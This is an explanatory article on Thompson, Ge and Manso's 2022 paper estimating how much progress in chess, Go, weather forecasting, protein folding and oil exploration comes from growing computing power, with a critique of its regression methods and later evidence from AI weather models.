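# Thompson, Ge and Manso on how much progress comes from computing power

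## The question the paper asks and the model it uses

In June 2022 Thompson, Ge and Manso, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, a working paper on how much of technical progress comes from faster computers. They compared performance with computing power over time in five fields: chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding (predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein) and oil exploration. Computing power here means the number of operations a field's computers performed, per second or in total. They concluded that computing power explains between 49% and 94% of the improvement. They also found that steady gains need exponentially growing computing power. To improve by the same amount every few years, forecasters and chess programmers have had to multiply their computing power by the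 same factor each time.

Neil Thompson, the lead author, has degrees in economics and computer science and directs FutureTech, an MIT group that studies progress in computing, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's profile *Neil Thompson*. Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso worked on the paper as research assistants, according to MIT News' *Q&A* with Thompson. Thompson was already citing the paper as an unpublished manuscript in 2020, before its release. No journal version seems to have appeared. FutureTech's page for the paper names no journal, and *Neil C. Thompson*, an online bibliography of his computer science papers, lists it only as a 2022 preprint.

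### Why count operations instead of dollars

Economists usually estimate what computers contribute to an industry by comparing companies' spending on information technology (IT) with results. Thompson told MIT News that this is difficult because this year's chip may cost the same as last year's but be much more powerful. Economists try to correct for the difference in quality, but it is hard to say how large the correction should be.

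The correction matters so much because of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 41% a year. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noted in 1965 that the count was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the forecast to every two years. Moore's Law describes what the industry achieved and is not a law of physics. For decades smaller transistors were also faster and cost less apiece, so the price of computing fell as the count rose. Chipmakers have fallen somewhat behind the two-year schedule since about 2010.

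AI chips have kept improving quickly by other means, including circuits specialized for the arithmetic that AI models use. In a later study from Thompson's group, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that NVIDIA's data center chips doubled their speed at 16-bit arithmetic every 1.43 years between 2007 and 2025. 16-bit numbers are short and imprecise, which AI tolerates well. Launch prices also rose, so performance per dollar grew more slowly, at about 41% a year, the old Moore's Law rate. Speed at 64-bit precision, which matters for scientific computing, doubled every 2.05 to 3.79 years, depending on the type of chip.

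With computing per dollar growing 41% a year, a flat budget buys about thirty times as much computing after ten years. An economist who looked only at the budget would see no change in input and would have to credit any improvement in results to something else.

Thompson had already studied AI by measuring computing directly instead of the money spent on it. For *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues went through 1,058 research papers on deep learning (AI built from many-layered neural networks) and extracted how much computing each system had used. Their first measure was the number of operations in a single pass through the network. Many papers did not report this, so for those they used what they called the hardware burden, which is the number of processors times the speed of each times how long they ran. For example, eight processors that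 each perform ten trillion operations a second for ten days have a hardware burden of about 7 × 10^19 operations. This measure is cruder because it assumes the processors ran at full speed, which real programs seldom reach. The 2022 paper applies the same idea of measuring computing to fields outside deep learning, with units that vary by field.

### The production function

A production function is an equation that says how much output a given set of inputs yields. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* starts from a standard one, with computing power as an input of its own:

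Y = A · L^α · K^β · IT^γ

Y is output, which here means performance, such as the playing strength of a chess program or the accuracy of a forecast. L is labour, the people who do the work. K is ordinary physical capital, such as buildings and drilling rigs. IT is computing power. A covers everything that makes the same inputs yield more, including better algorithms. The exponents α, β and γ (alpha, beta and gamma) measure how strongly output responds to each input. If γ is 0.05, then 1% more computing power gives about 0.05% more output.

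A γ of 0.05 sounds negligible, since ten times the computing power raises output by only 12% (10^0.05 is 1.12). Economists normally deal with far larger exponents. For physical capital, Thompson, Ge and Manso cite a range of 0.25 to 0.4 from Crafts and Woltjer's *Growth accounting in economic history* (2021). At those values, ten times the capital would raise output by 78% to 151%.

But the number of buildings doesn't grow tenfold in a decade, whereas computing power has grown far more than any other input. If each tenfold increase in computing power raises output by 12%, a millionfold increase roughly doubles it. Thompson told MIT News that computing power in weather prediction has grown a trillionfold, which would roughly quadruple output with the same exponent.

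The arithmetic is easier to see in growth rates, where the multiplication in the formula turns into a sum:

growth of Y = growth of A + α · growth of L + β · growth of K + γ · growth of IT

Each input contributes its exponent times its growth rate to the growth of output. The paper's condition for computing power to matter is e^(vγ) > 1, where v is the growth rate of computing power and γ is its exponent. The left side is the factor by which growing computing power multiplies output each year. Under Moore's Law v is about 0.35, so with γ at 0.05 the factor is 1.017, or growth of 1.7% a year. Taken literally, though, the condition excludes almost nothing, because any positive growth rate and any positive exponent satisfy it. If both were 0.01, the factor would be 1.0001, which meets the condition even though output would take roughly 7,000 years to double. The size of vγ is what matters, particularly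 relative to the other terms in the sum.

Thompson, Ge and Manso drop labour and ordinary capital from the equation because both change slowly compared with computing power. This is reasonable as a simplification, but slow growth alone doesn't justify it, because the slow inputs have the larger exponents. Suppose that capital grows 3% a year with an exponent of 0.3, while computing power doubles every two years with an exponent of 0.05. After forty years, computing power has grown a millionfold and doubled output. Capital has grown only a little more than threefold, yet it has raised output by 43%. The case for leaving capital out is stronger where computing power grew faster, so it is stronger for weather prediction than for a field that only kept pace with Moore's Law. Where labour and capital grew alongside computing power, an equation without them will tend to overstate computing power's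 effect.

The comparison with physical capital also needs care, because a γ for chess is not really the same kind of number as a γ for a national economy. In growth accounting, Y is usually the value of what an economy produces, and it makes sense to say that this value rose by 10%. Chess strength is measured in Elo points, a scale on which a 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one, and only the differences between ratings mean anything. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change the prediction for any game, but it would make a 100-point gain a smaller percentage increase, and so make γ smaller.

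### Power law or logarithm

The production function makes output a power law of computing power, so each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies output by the same factor (1.12 in the example above). The paper's main finding, however, is a logarithmic relationship, in which each tenfold increase adds the same amount to output. In weather prediction, for instance, ten times the computing power improves three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree, so improving them by a whole degree would take a thousand times as much.

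Both curves show diminishing returns and are hard to tell apart over a limited range. In the table, both start at an output of 100 and are set to agree again after a millionfold increase in computing power.

| Computing power, as a multiple of the start | Output under a power law (γ = 0.05) | Output under a logarithmic relationship |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 112 | 117 |
| 1,000 | 141 | 150 |
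| 1 million | 200 | 200 |
| 1 trillion | 398 | 300 |
| 1 million trillion | 794 | 400 |

Up to a million, the two columns differ by at most about 6%, a gap that noisy data could easily hide. Beyond that they diverge. Under the logarithmic relationship, every further 100 points of output requires another millionfold increase in computing power. Under the power law, the first 100-point gain also requires a millionfold increase, but the next requires a factor of about 3,300 and the one after that about 315. A power law with a small exponent still requires large increases in computing power, but the multiple needed for each equal gain shrinks as output rises.

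Thompson's earlier work on deep learning shows how much the choice of curve can affect projections. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues fitted a power law with an exponent of 0.11 to results on ImageNet, a standard test in which a program has to say what is in a photograph. On that curve, ten times the computing cut the error rate by about 22%, and halving the error took roughly 500 times as much. They also tried a curve on which computing needs grow exponentially with performance, and judged that the two described the existing data about equally well. When they extended both curves, lowering the error rate from 11.5%, the best at the time, to 5% required 100,000 times more computing under the power law and ten trillion times more under the exponential curve. For an error rate of 1%, the two projections differed by a factor of 10^92.

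Thompson, Ge and Manso seem to have been unsure how surprising their logarithmic result is. In the 2022 abstract, they contrast it with economic theory, which "typically assumes a power-law relationship". In the abstract posted in January 2023 for *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2023), they call the same finding "in line with economic theory" and leave out the percentages. Diminishing returns are ordinary in economics, but the paper's own production function does not imply a strictly logarithmic curve. If output follows such a curve, γ falls as output rises rather than staying constant, and any single value is an average over the period studied.

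The unit of output also matters here. A fixed number of Elo points multiplies the expected odds of winning by a fixed factor, so if Elo rises with the logarithm of computing power, the same chess results follow a power law when measured in odds.

### Regression and R²

Thompson, Ge and Manso use regression, the standard way to fit a line to scattered data, to find out which relationship holds and how closely. Each chess program can be plotted as a dot whose height is the program's strength and whose distance from the left edge of the chart is the computing power it used. The usual regression line is the straight line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the dots.

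The newest programs use thousands or millions of times more computing power than the oldest, so on an ordinary chart nearly all the dots would crowd against the left edge. A logarithmic axis spreads them out by giving equal space to equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100. If only the horizontal axis is logarithmic, a logarithmic relationship appears as a straight line, and its slope is the gain from each tenfold increase. If both axes are logarithmic, the power law appears as a straight line with slope γ. Del Sozzo and colleagues used the same method to find their doubling times. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of chip speed against the year of release and calculated the growth rate from its slope.

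A regression will fit a line to any set of dots, even if they show no pattern, so it needs a measure of how well the line fits. The usual one is R², the share of variance explained. Suppose someone had to guess each program's strength without knowing its computing power. The best single guess would be the average, and the squared errors might add up to 200. If guessing from the regression line reduced that total to 30, the line would have removed 170 of the 200, giving an R² of 170/200, or 0.85. An R² of 0 means that the line does no better than the average, and an R² of 1 means that every dot lies exactly on the line.

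The 49% and 94% in the paper's headline claim are shares of variance. They measure how tightly the dots gather around a line, which is fairly loosely in the field with the lowest figure and very closely in the field with the highest. This doesn't settle whether they are also shares of progress.

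## Five domains: what was measured and what was found

The 49% comes from the game of Go and the 94% from temperature forecasts three days ahead. For each domain, the table shows the slope of the regression line that Thompson, Ge and Manso fitted (the change with ten times the computing power) and how quickly computing power grew. GDT_TS is a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a predicted protein structure matches the measured one. NOAA is the US government's weather and ocean agency.

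| Domain | Performance | Computing power | Observations | Change with ten times the computing power | R² | Yearly growth in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | Positions examined per second | 31 | +242 points | 0.88 | 38% |
| Go | Elo rating | Operations per second | 104 | +246 points | 0.49 | 95% |
| Weather (NOAA) | Temperature error, 3 to 7 days ahead | Capacity of the whole system, in operations per second | 18 to 22 | −0.30 to −0.36 °F | 0.73 to 0.94 | 51% |
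| Protein folding | GDT_TS | Total operations | 5 | +6.7 points | 0.87 | 145% (not statistically significant) |
| Oil (BP) | Success rate of offshore exploratory wells | Operations per second of the company's computers | 33 | +43 percentage points, after removing a time trend | 0.85 of what is left after removing the trend | 70% |

All the slopes are statistically significant. If computing power had no connection with performance, chance would produce slopes this steep less than 1% of the time, or less than 5% of the time for proteins.

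### Chess

A chess program looks ahead through the possible moves and replies, then estimates how good the resulting positions are, for example by counting the pieces each side has left. With ten possible moves at each turn, looking four turns ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and six turns ahead means a million. Each further turn multiplies the work by ten. If each further turn adds about the same playing strength, strength will rise with the logarithm of computing power. Real positions usually offer more than ten moves, but programs save work by skipping sequences of moves that cannot affect the choice. They can also use extra computing power to judge each position more carefully instead of looking further ahead.

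Thompson, Ge and Manso collected computer chess results from 1957, when Alex Bernstein's program could play a full game on an IBM mainframe, to 2019. Up to 2006 they used games between programs and people. For later years they used the World Computer Chess Championship, where programs play each other, because programs had become too strong for human opponents.

The Elo system rates players by their results against one another. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, and a player who leads by D points has an expected score per game of

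1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the gap between the actual and expected scores, so an upset changes ratings more than a predictable win. For a lead of 242 points, the formula and the official table of the International Chess Federation (FIDE, 2023) both give an expected score of 0.80 per game. Over ten games, the stronger program should score about eight points, for instance from seven wins, two draws and a loss.

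An outside estimate supports the slope of 242 points. IBM engineers planning Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, expected about 200 points from each tenfold increase in speed. The line also fits the data fairly closely, with ratings typically about 180 points above or below it.

Both axes have weaknesses. Elo ratings are only valid within a group of players connected by games, either directly or through common opponents, so a scale that combines games against people with games between programs is least reliable where the two are joined. Positions per second is an imperfect measure of computing power. More efficient code examines more positions on the same machine, so some programming improvements are counted as extra computing power. The measure understates the computing power used by a program such as DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017), which does more computation to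 evaluate each position and can therefore perform a huge number of operations while examining relatively few positions.

### Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player has about 200 possible moves at each turn, compared with 37 in chess, according to Gelly, Kocsis and colleagues (2012) in *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*. Positions are also much harder to judge. Counting pieces works well in chess, but the best formulas of this kind judged Go positions only as well as a beginner.

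In 2006 programmers got around both problems by using Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a position by playing many partly random games from it to the end. The program starts each game with the most promising moves found so far, but also gives some weight to moves it has rarely tried. Once the game reaches a position outside the program's stored tree of positions, the program chooses moves by a simple randomized rule until the game ends. It then updates the win count of every move along the way and adds one new position to the tree. With more computing power, the program can play more games, so its estimates become more accurate and its tree grows deeper. Gelly and colleagues report that Go programs rose from weak to strong amateur level on the full board, and to professional level on a small 9-by-9 board.

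This jump may help explain why Go has the lowest R². Programs from 2005 and 2010 could run on equally fast hardware and still differ greatly in strength, which a line based on computing power alone cannot account for. Ratings typically lie almost 400 points from the line, more than twice the distance in chess.

The ratings are also rougher. Thompson, Ge and Manso inferred each program's rank from the rank of its human opponent and the handicap, the number of extra stones the weaker side places before play starts. One stone is worth about one amateur rank, so a program that needs two extra stones to play evenly against a 3-dan amateur is at about 1-dan level. They then converted ranks to Elo with a formula from the European Go Federation. Such a rating may be based on very few games.

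Thompson, Ge and Manso found little information about the hardware of early Go programs, so their analysis starts in 1990. They contacted developers and players to fill gaps. The figures can be uncertain even for famous systems. They assumed every modern chip was equivalent to 16 processors in order to compare Deep Blue with DeepMind's AlphaGo, which defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They note that one of AlphaGo's specialized AI chips has about 65,000 multiplication units.

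### Weather prediction

Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and use the laws of physics to calculate changes in each box's temperature, wind and pressure. Smaller boxes capture mountains and storms better, but halving their length, width and height produces eight times as many boxes and so requires about eight times the computing power. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts reduced the width of its boxes from 210 kilometers in 1979 to 9 kilometers in 2016. Thompson, Ge and Manso cite a 2016 estimate that moving to 1 kilometer, with more vertical levels and variables, would take roughly 2,000 times the computing power.

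Forecasters also run the same model many times from slightly different starting conditions, because small errors in today's measurements can grow into large errors in next week's forecast. This can multiply the computing needed by 50 to 100. *Exascale Computing and Data Handling* (Govett, Bah and colleagues, 2024) lists other uses of computing power that have improved forecasts, such as better ways of combining observations with the model and adding oceans, sea ice and rivers.

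The performance measure is the average size of the error in forecasts of daily high and low temperatures. For forecasts three days ahead, it fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. NOAA's computing power grew 51% a year over those 45 years, or roughly 120-million-fold, which is about eight tenfold increases. The fitted line falls by a third of a degree for each tenfold increase, which implies a total fall of 2.7 °F, close to the actual 2.8 °F. Thompson, Ge and Manso fitted the line to these same data, so the match does not independently confirm it.

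The errors come from NOAA's Weather Prediction Center, whose *Annual Mean Absolute Error Charts* compare the center's own forecasts with the computer guidance available to its forecasters. The errors therefore reflect the forecasters' judgment and the statistical methods behind the guidance, as well as the computer models.

The slope hardly changes with the length of the forecast, but R² drops from 0.90 or more at three to five days to 0.76 at six days and 0.73 at seven. R² probably drops because the records are shorter, not because computing power matters less for longer forecasts. The Weather Prediction Center began forecasting six and seven days ahead only in 1998, so those series cover a much smaller increase in computing power and a smaller fall in errors. Typical distances from the line are about the same, roughly 0.2 °F in nearly every case, so this scatter makes up a larger share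 of the total variation in the six- and seven-day series.

The dates also suggest that there are few early observations. The three- to five-day series have 22 observations and the six- and seven-day series have 18. If all the series include the same recent years, only four of the 22 observations date from before 1998, although the center has error data for every year from 1972 to 1995.

Thompson, Ge and Manso measure NOAA's computing power by the capacity of its whole system, not by the number of operations used to calculate a forecast. They argue that the two should move together, because practitioners told them that the time allowed for calculating a forecast has been quite stable. But programs seldom use a machine's full capacity. Govett and colleagues cite a 2017 report that most weather and climate models used less than 5% of their processors' peak speed. If that share has stayed constant,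 the estimated improvement of a third of a degree for each tenfold increase in capacity also applies to operations. If the share has fallen as machines became more complex, operations grew more slowly than capacity, and each tenfold increase in operations brought a larger improvement.

### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. A medium-sized chain could fold in perhaps 10^300 ways, far too many to check one by one. One approach is to generate many candidate shapes and pick the most plausible, and more computing power allows more candidates. DeepMind's AlphaFold systems instead use neural networks that learn from known structures, and much of their computing goes into training.

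Researchers test their methods in a regular contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction), where they predict protein structures that laboratories have measured. The GDT_TS score shows how closely a prediction matches the measured structure when one is laid over the other. It is the average of the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter). If those percentages are 40, 60, 80 and 100, the score is 70. Thompson, Ge and Manso used the hardest category, in which no similar protein with a known structure can serve as a template.

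CASP publishes the scores, but hardly any teams reported how much computing they used. Thompson, Ge and Manso went through about 200 papers and found usable figures for only five systems, including the first two versions of AlphaFold. They guessed the figure for the first AlphaFold by taking it to be four times that of ProSPr, another prediction program, and warned that this might leave out much of the computing used to train AlphaFold.

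The five systems span a 100,000-fold range of computing power, which helps to reveal a slope, but five points are too few to estimate it precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 11 points of GDT_TS for each tenfold increase in computing power. The R² of 0.87 is also less convincing than the similar figure for chess, because one badly estimated system could change it considerably. Thompson, Ge and Manso recognized the problem and added a separate test with data from Rosetta@home, which runs folding calculations on volunteers' computers.

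The evidence for the growth rate of 145% a year is weaker still. The year a system appeared explains only 16% of the variation in computing power among the five systems, and the data are compatible with no growth.

### Oil exploration

Before drilling, oil companies send sound waves into the ground and record the echoes from layers of rock. Computers use the echoes to reconstruct a picture of the rock by solving equations for how waves travel through different materials. In the late 1970s computers were too slow to do this fully for complex geology, so surveyors collected two-dimensional slices. Three-dimensional surveys were possible by 1982, and by 1991 companies could repeat a survey to see how a field had changed over time. Thompson, Ge and Manso cite a success rate of 70% for wells drilled with three-dimensional surveys, compared with 30% to 35% without them.

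Thompson, Ge and Manso planned to study BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Total, but ended up studying only BP. ExxonMobil and Total had too few data points. They dropped Chevron because its records looked unreliable. Its success rate fell sharply in 1992 without explanation, and often jumped between 0% and 100% from one year to the next.

Thompson, Ge and Manso looked at BP's offshore wells in areas where nobody had drilled before, since these depend most on seismic surveys. Each of the 33 observations is the success rate for wells in one depth range in one year. All depth ranges in the same year share one figure for BP's computing power, so there are fewer than 33 independent observations.

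Oil exploration gets harder as companies use up the easy sites. Thompson, Ge and Manso estimated that with constant computing power, BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year. After removing this trend, they found that each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in the success rate. The R² of 0.85 applies only to the variation that remained, so it is not comparable with the other R² values.

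Neither estimate can hold literally over a long period. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, or 5.3 factors of ten. At 43 points per factor of ten, that would add 228 percentage points to the success rate, while 21 years of harder drilling would subtract 294. A success rate can't change by more than 100 points. The estimates describe two large effects that mostly cancel out, and they are hard to separate because BP's computing power rose so steadily. The calendar year alone accounts for 94% of the variation in the logarithm of its computing power. A somewhat different assumption about how quickly drilling got harder could therefore greatly change the estimated benefit of computing power.

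### Growth rates and units

The computing power used in chess grew 38% a year, close to the 41% of Moore's Law. In Go, weather prediction and oil exploration, it grew faster than Moore's Law, which means people were buying or renting bigger systems as well as newer ones.

The yearly rates in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* are more reliable than the total increases, which contradict one another. For chess, one passage gives a factor of 100 million since 1957 and another gives 140. At 38% a year, computing power would grow about 500-million-fold between 1957 and 2019, so 140 cannot refer to the whole period. For Go, the paper gives both a hundred-billionfold and a 390-millionfold increase, and only the smaller one fits 95% a year since 1990. For weather, the totals are nearly a trillion and 1.6 million. Thompson still used the trillion figure, for 1955 to 2019, in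 a 2024 presentation, according to the Computing Research Association's *How Big Trends in Computing Are Shaping Science* (2024). But growth of 51% a year from 1956 to 2017 yields only about a hundred billion. Some of the smaller totals may cover shorter periods, though Thompson, Ge and Manso give no dates for them. These discrepancies do not directly affect the slopes, which come from the individual observations.

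The slopes cannot show in which field computing power matters most, because a third of a degree, 6.7 points of GDT_TS and 43 percentage points have no common scale. The measures of computing power also differ. If a team runs the same machine for ten times as long, its computing power rises tenfold by the protein measure, which counts total operations, but stays the same by the weather measure, which counts capacity. Even the close match between chess and Go, at 242 and 246 Elo points, may be a coincidence. The chess figure refers to positions per second and the Go figure to operations per second, and the Go ratings are converted from amateur ranks.

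## Does computing power explain the progress?

A high R² cannot show whether computing power caused the progress, because any two series that rise or fall steadily over the same years will fit a line well. NOAA's computing power grew so steadily that the calendar year alone accounts for 98% of the variation in its logarithm. Forecast errors would therefore fit the date almost as well as they fit NOAA's computing power, and they would also fit anything else that improved steadily over those decades, such as weather satellites.

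Thompson, Ge and Manso treat R² as the share of progress due to computing power. In chess, they attribute 88% of the variation in strength to computing power and the other 12% to everything else, including algorithms that improved independently of it. But if algorithms improved steadily while computers got faster, the 88% would include much of the algorithms' contribution.

### The case for cause and effect

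Thompson, Ge and Manso concede that data like theirs would not normally establish causation. Their main argument in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* rests on experiments that engineers in these fields run before they buy computers. NOAA's engineers can take a calculation that has to finish in one hour and give it two. If the forecast improves, the result supports a request for a machine that can do the longer calculation in an hour.

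They also note that owners have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these systems, and that each of the four oil companies in the original plan had a more powerful supercomputer than the one NOAA used for national weather forecasts. If more computing power had not helped, they argue, the owners could have bought newer hardware and kept their costs flat or lower. Thompson also told MIT News that NOAA's computing power grew in a few big jumps, and that when a new machine arrives, "performance really jumps".

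The test runs are good evidence that more computing power improves forecasts, because little else changes between the one-hour and two-hour runs. But they don't show how much of 45 years of progress came from computing power. The spending doesn't show this either. It shows only that the buyers expected the next machine to be worth its price. The sudden jumps would be more informative, and the paper's appendix has a test that should detect them.

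### First differences

The test relates each change in performance between consecutive observations to the change in computing power. A steady trend adds about the same amount to every change, so it can't make the larger gains coincide with the larger increases in computing power.

| Domain | Change with ten times the computing power, fitted line | Same, first differences | R², first differences | Observations, first differences |
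|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | +242 Elo | +93 Elo | 0.03 | 82 |
| Go | +246 Elo | +209 Elo | 0.24 | 103 |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | −0.33 °F | −0.21 °F | 0.37 | 21 |
| Weather, 4 to 7 days ahead | −0.30 to −0.36 °F | −0.06 to −0.17 °F (not significant) | 0.00 to 0.08 | 17 to 21 |
| Protein folding | +6.7 points | +7.5 points | 0.95 | 4 |
| Oil (BP) | +43 percentage points | +22 percentage points | 0.18 | 27 |

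All the slopes still point in the expected direction, but most are smaller. The result for Go holds up best. In weather prediction, the jumps that Thompson described are clear only for forecasts three days ahead. There are only four observations for proteins, which is too few to say much.

The chess result is weak, because chance would produce a slope this large almost 10% of the time even if computing power had no effect. The data also look odd. The test uses 82 changes, although the main regression had only 31 programs. The test's typical error is almost 1,800 Elo points, about ten times the main regression's.

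Computing power could have a large effect even if the slope in this test is small. Thompson, Ge and Manso note that the test measures only immediate gains, while programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine. Errors in the estimates of computing power also shrink the slope. An error of a factor of two hardly matters when computing power varies by a factor of a hundred million, but it can be much larger than the difference between one program and the next.

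The test can also overstate the role of computing power, because it cannot separate hardware from methods when both improve sharply at the same time. AlphaGo had far more processors than earlier Go programs and also a new design, so part of the Go slope probably reflects the work of DeepMind's researchers rather than computing power.

### From a slope to a share of progress

A more direct way to estimate computing power's share of progress is to multiply the slope by the yearly growth in computing power, in factors of ten, and divide by the yearly gain in performance. Thompson, Ge and Manso describe this quantity in their theory but report R² instead. Their published figures are enough to calculate it for three domains. In chess, computing power grew by 0.14 factors of ten a year. With a slope of 242 Elo points per factor of ten, that gives 34 points a year, or 90% of the actual gain of 37.6.

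| Domain | Yearly gain | Share, using the fitted line | Share, using first differences | 95% range for the first-difference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 37.6 Elo | 90% | 35% | below 0% to 76% |
| Go | 84 Elo | 85% | 72% | 47% to 97% |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | 0.062 °F | 95% | 62% | 23% to 100% |

The shares based on the fitted line are high, but they would be high even if computing power had no effect. When two series rise together, the slope is roughly the growth rate of performance divided by that of computing power, so multiplying it by the growth in computing power gives back the total gain. If the series have steady trends but are otherwise unrelated, the calculated share is the R² between computing power and the calendar year. That R² is 88% for chess, 74% for Go and 98% for weather, close to the shares in the table. The first-difference shares are better evidence, though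 their ranges are very wide.

The Go results also show why R² is a poor measure of the share of progress. The wide scatter in strength lowers R² to 49%, but growing computing power could account for most of the average rise. The Go shares also compare growth in computing power since 1990 with an average yearly gain in strength since the 1970s. If Go programs improved faster after 1990 than before, both shares are too high.

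### Holding the method fixed

A cleaner test is to give the same program different amounts of computing power. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) did this with Stockfish, a free program that has been among the strongest for about a decade. Version 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing power to play as well as version 13, from 2021. Over the same eight years, good home-computer processors costing less than $1,000 became only about eight times as fast.

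Eight times the computing power raised the old version's rating by 189 points. The new version was rated 379 points higher than the old one on an independent list, and 631 points higher in the Stockfish team's own tests, which exaggerate differences because the program plays only against versions of itself. Hippke concluded that computing power explains 30% to 50% of the progress.

Even that share may be too high. Programs on the rating list run at a standard speed, so the 379 points seem to measure only the improvement in software. The 189 points from hardware would then be added to these, and computing power's share would be about a third. All the games were fast, at 30 seconds or less, and slower games could give a different result. Hippke also tried Rebel 6, a much older program, but Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the gap was too large to measure.

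An earlier experiment, Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), instead slowed a modern chess program down by limiting how many positions it could examine. With a limit set to match an ordinary 1994 PC, Stockfish 8 still played at Garry Kasparov's level. Deep Blue had needed 480 specialized chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997. By this estimate, better methods had the same effect as 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power.

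These experiments also provide an estimate of the gain from computing power that a shared trend can't distort. Stockfish 3 gained the equivalent of about 210 Elo points from each tenfold increase in computing power, and Stockfish 8 about 170. The first figure is much closer to the paper's 242 than to the 93 from first differences, and the second is about midway between them. If older programs benefited equally, computing power would account for roughly 65% to 78% of the gain in chess since 1957. So computing power may well explain most of the long-run progress but only a minority of Stockfish's progress since 2013, a period in which its programmers were improving it unusually quickly.

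The evidence on proteins is much less favorable. The team behind Rosetta@home ran its program with increasing amounts of computing power, which let the program generate more candidate shapes for each protein. Thompson, Ge and Manso write that performance rose by 3% to 8% with each tenfold increase, but their table shows gains of only 0.003 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the percentages in the text appear to be ten times too high. The gains in the table equal 0.3 to 0.8 points of GDT_TS, or about 1% of the score.

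For the hardest proteins, the gain was 0.3 points, compared with 6.7 points across the five different systems. Most of the difference between those systems therefore seems to come from how they used their computing power. Generating more candidate shapes would not have given Rosetta the trained neural networks that AlphaFold used.

Thompson has a reasonable reply. He told MIT News that users "must constantly redesign their algorithms" to exploit 10 or 100 times more computing power, and much of the ingenuity in these fields goes into that redesign. AlphaFold's method would have been useless on a computer from 1990. The paper's conclusion credits both computing power and "the algorithm changes needed to harness it", which is easier to defend than the abstract's claim, which mentions only computing power.

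When the gains from better methods and better machines depend on each other, there is no unique way to divide the credit. Suppose an old method scores 100 on an old computer and 110 on a new one, while a new method scores 105 on the old computer and 150 on the new one. Replacing both adds 50 points. The computer accounts for 10 of them if it is replaced first, but 45 if the method is replaced first. Hippke saw a similar pattern in chess, where modern software had a smaller advantage on very slow machines.

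### Exponential input for linear gains

The paper's other main finding is that steady gains need exponentially growing computing power. Thompson, Ge and Manso fitted both a logarithmic curve and a power law, and neither clearly fits better. The logarithmic curve has the higher R² in chess (0.88 against 0.80) and oil exploration (0.85 against 0.78). The power law has the higher R² in Go (0.63 against 0.49), and the two are nearly equal for proteins (0.87 and 0.88) and weather (a difference of at most 0.03).

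These comparisons are not strictly fair, because one R² refers to the variation in ratings and the other to the variation in their logarithms. A proper test would convert the power law's predictions back into Elo points or degrees and compare the errors in the same unit.

The logarithmic curve also can't hold indefinitely for weather. The error in three-day forecasts was 3.0 °F in 2017. On this curve, it would fall to zero after nine more tenfold increases in computing power and then turn negative. Under a power law, each tenfold increase cuts the error by the same percentage, so the error never reaches zero.

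In chess and Go, the finding depends on the unit of measurement, because a logarithmic relationship in Elo points is a power law in odds. In chess, ten times the computing power adds 242 points, which multiplies a player's expected odds by about four (10^(242/400)), so the exponent is about 0.6. That is larger than the 0.25 to 0.4 that economists find for physical capital, and more than ten times the 0.05 that Thompson, Ge and Manso report for chess ratings. Returns still diminish when measured in odds, but far less than in Elo points.

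### Weather forecasting since 2022

The weather data end in 2017, when forecasters still simulated the physics of the atmosphere. Since 2022, it has been possible to test the fitted line against AI models that learn from past weather how the atmosphere tends to change.

NOAA began using an AI weather model called AIGFS in December 2025. It is a version of Google DeepMind's GraphCast that NOAA trained further, partly on its own data. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that AIGFS is generally more accurate than NOAA's main physics-based model and needs about 0.3% of the computing resources for each forecast. On the fitted line relating computing power to forecast error, a cut that large would add about 0.8 °F to the error of three-day temperature forecasts, undoing about 13 years of progress.

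The 0.3% figure somewhat overstates the AI model's efficiency, because AIGFS divides the atmosphere into boxes about 28 kilometers wide, compared with 13 for the physics-based model. NOAA also has an AI system that makes 31 slightly different forecasts at once. It uses about 9% of the computing resources of a physics-based system with boxes of the same size, and performs about as well. Combining the two systems gives the best results.

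The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) reports similar gains from its own AI model, which it put into service in February 2025. According to ECMWF (2025), the model beats physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures and uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. ECMWF also reported gains of up to 20% for a version that makes 51 forecasts at once, including for surface temperature, the quantity in the paper's regression.

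DeepMind's newer model predicts hurricanes three days ahead as well as earlier models did two days ahead, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP report. Before Hurricane Isaias struck Florida in October 2026, the model predicted the right stretch of coast from the start, while conventional models at first predicted a track toward Louisiana, according to Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

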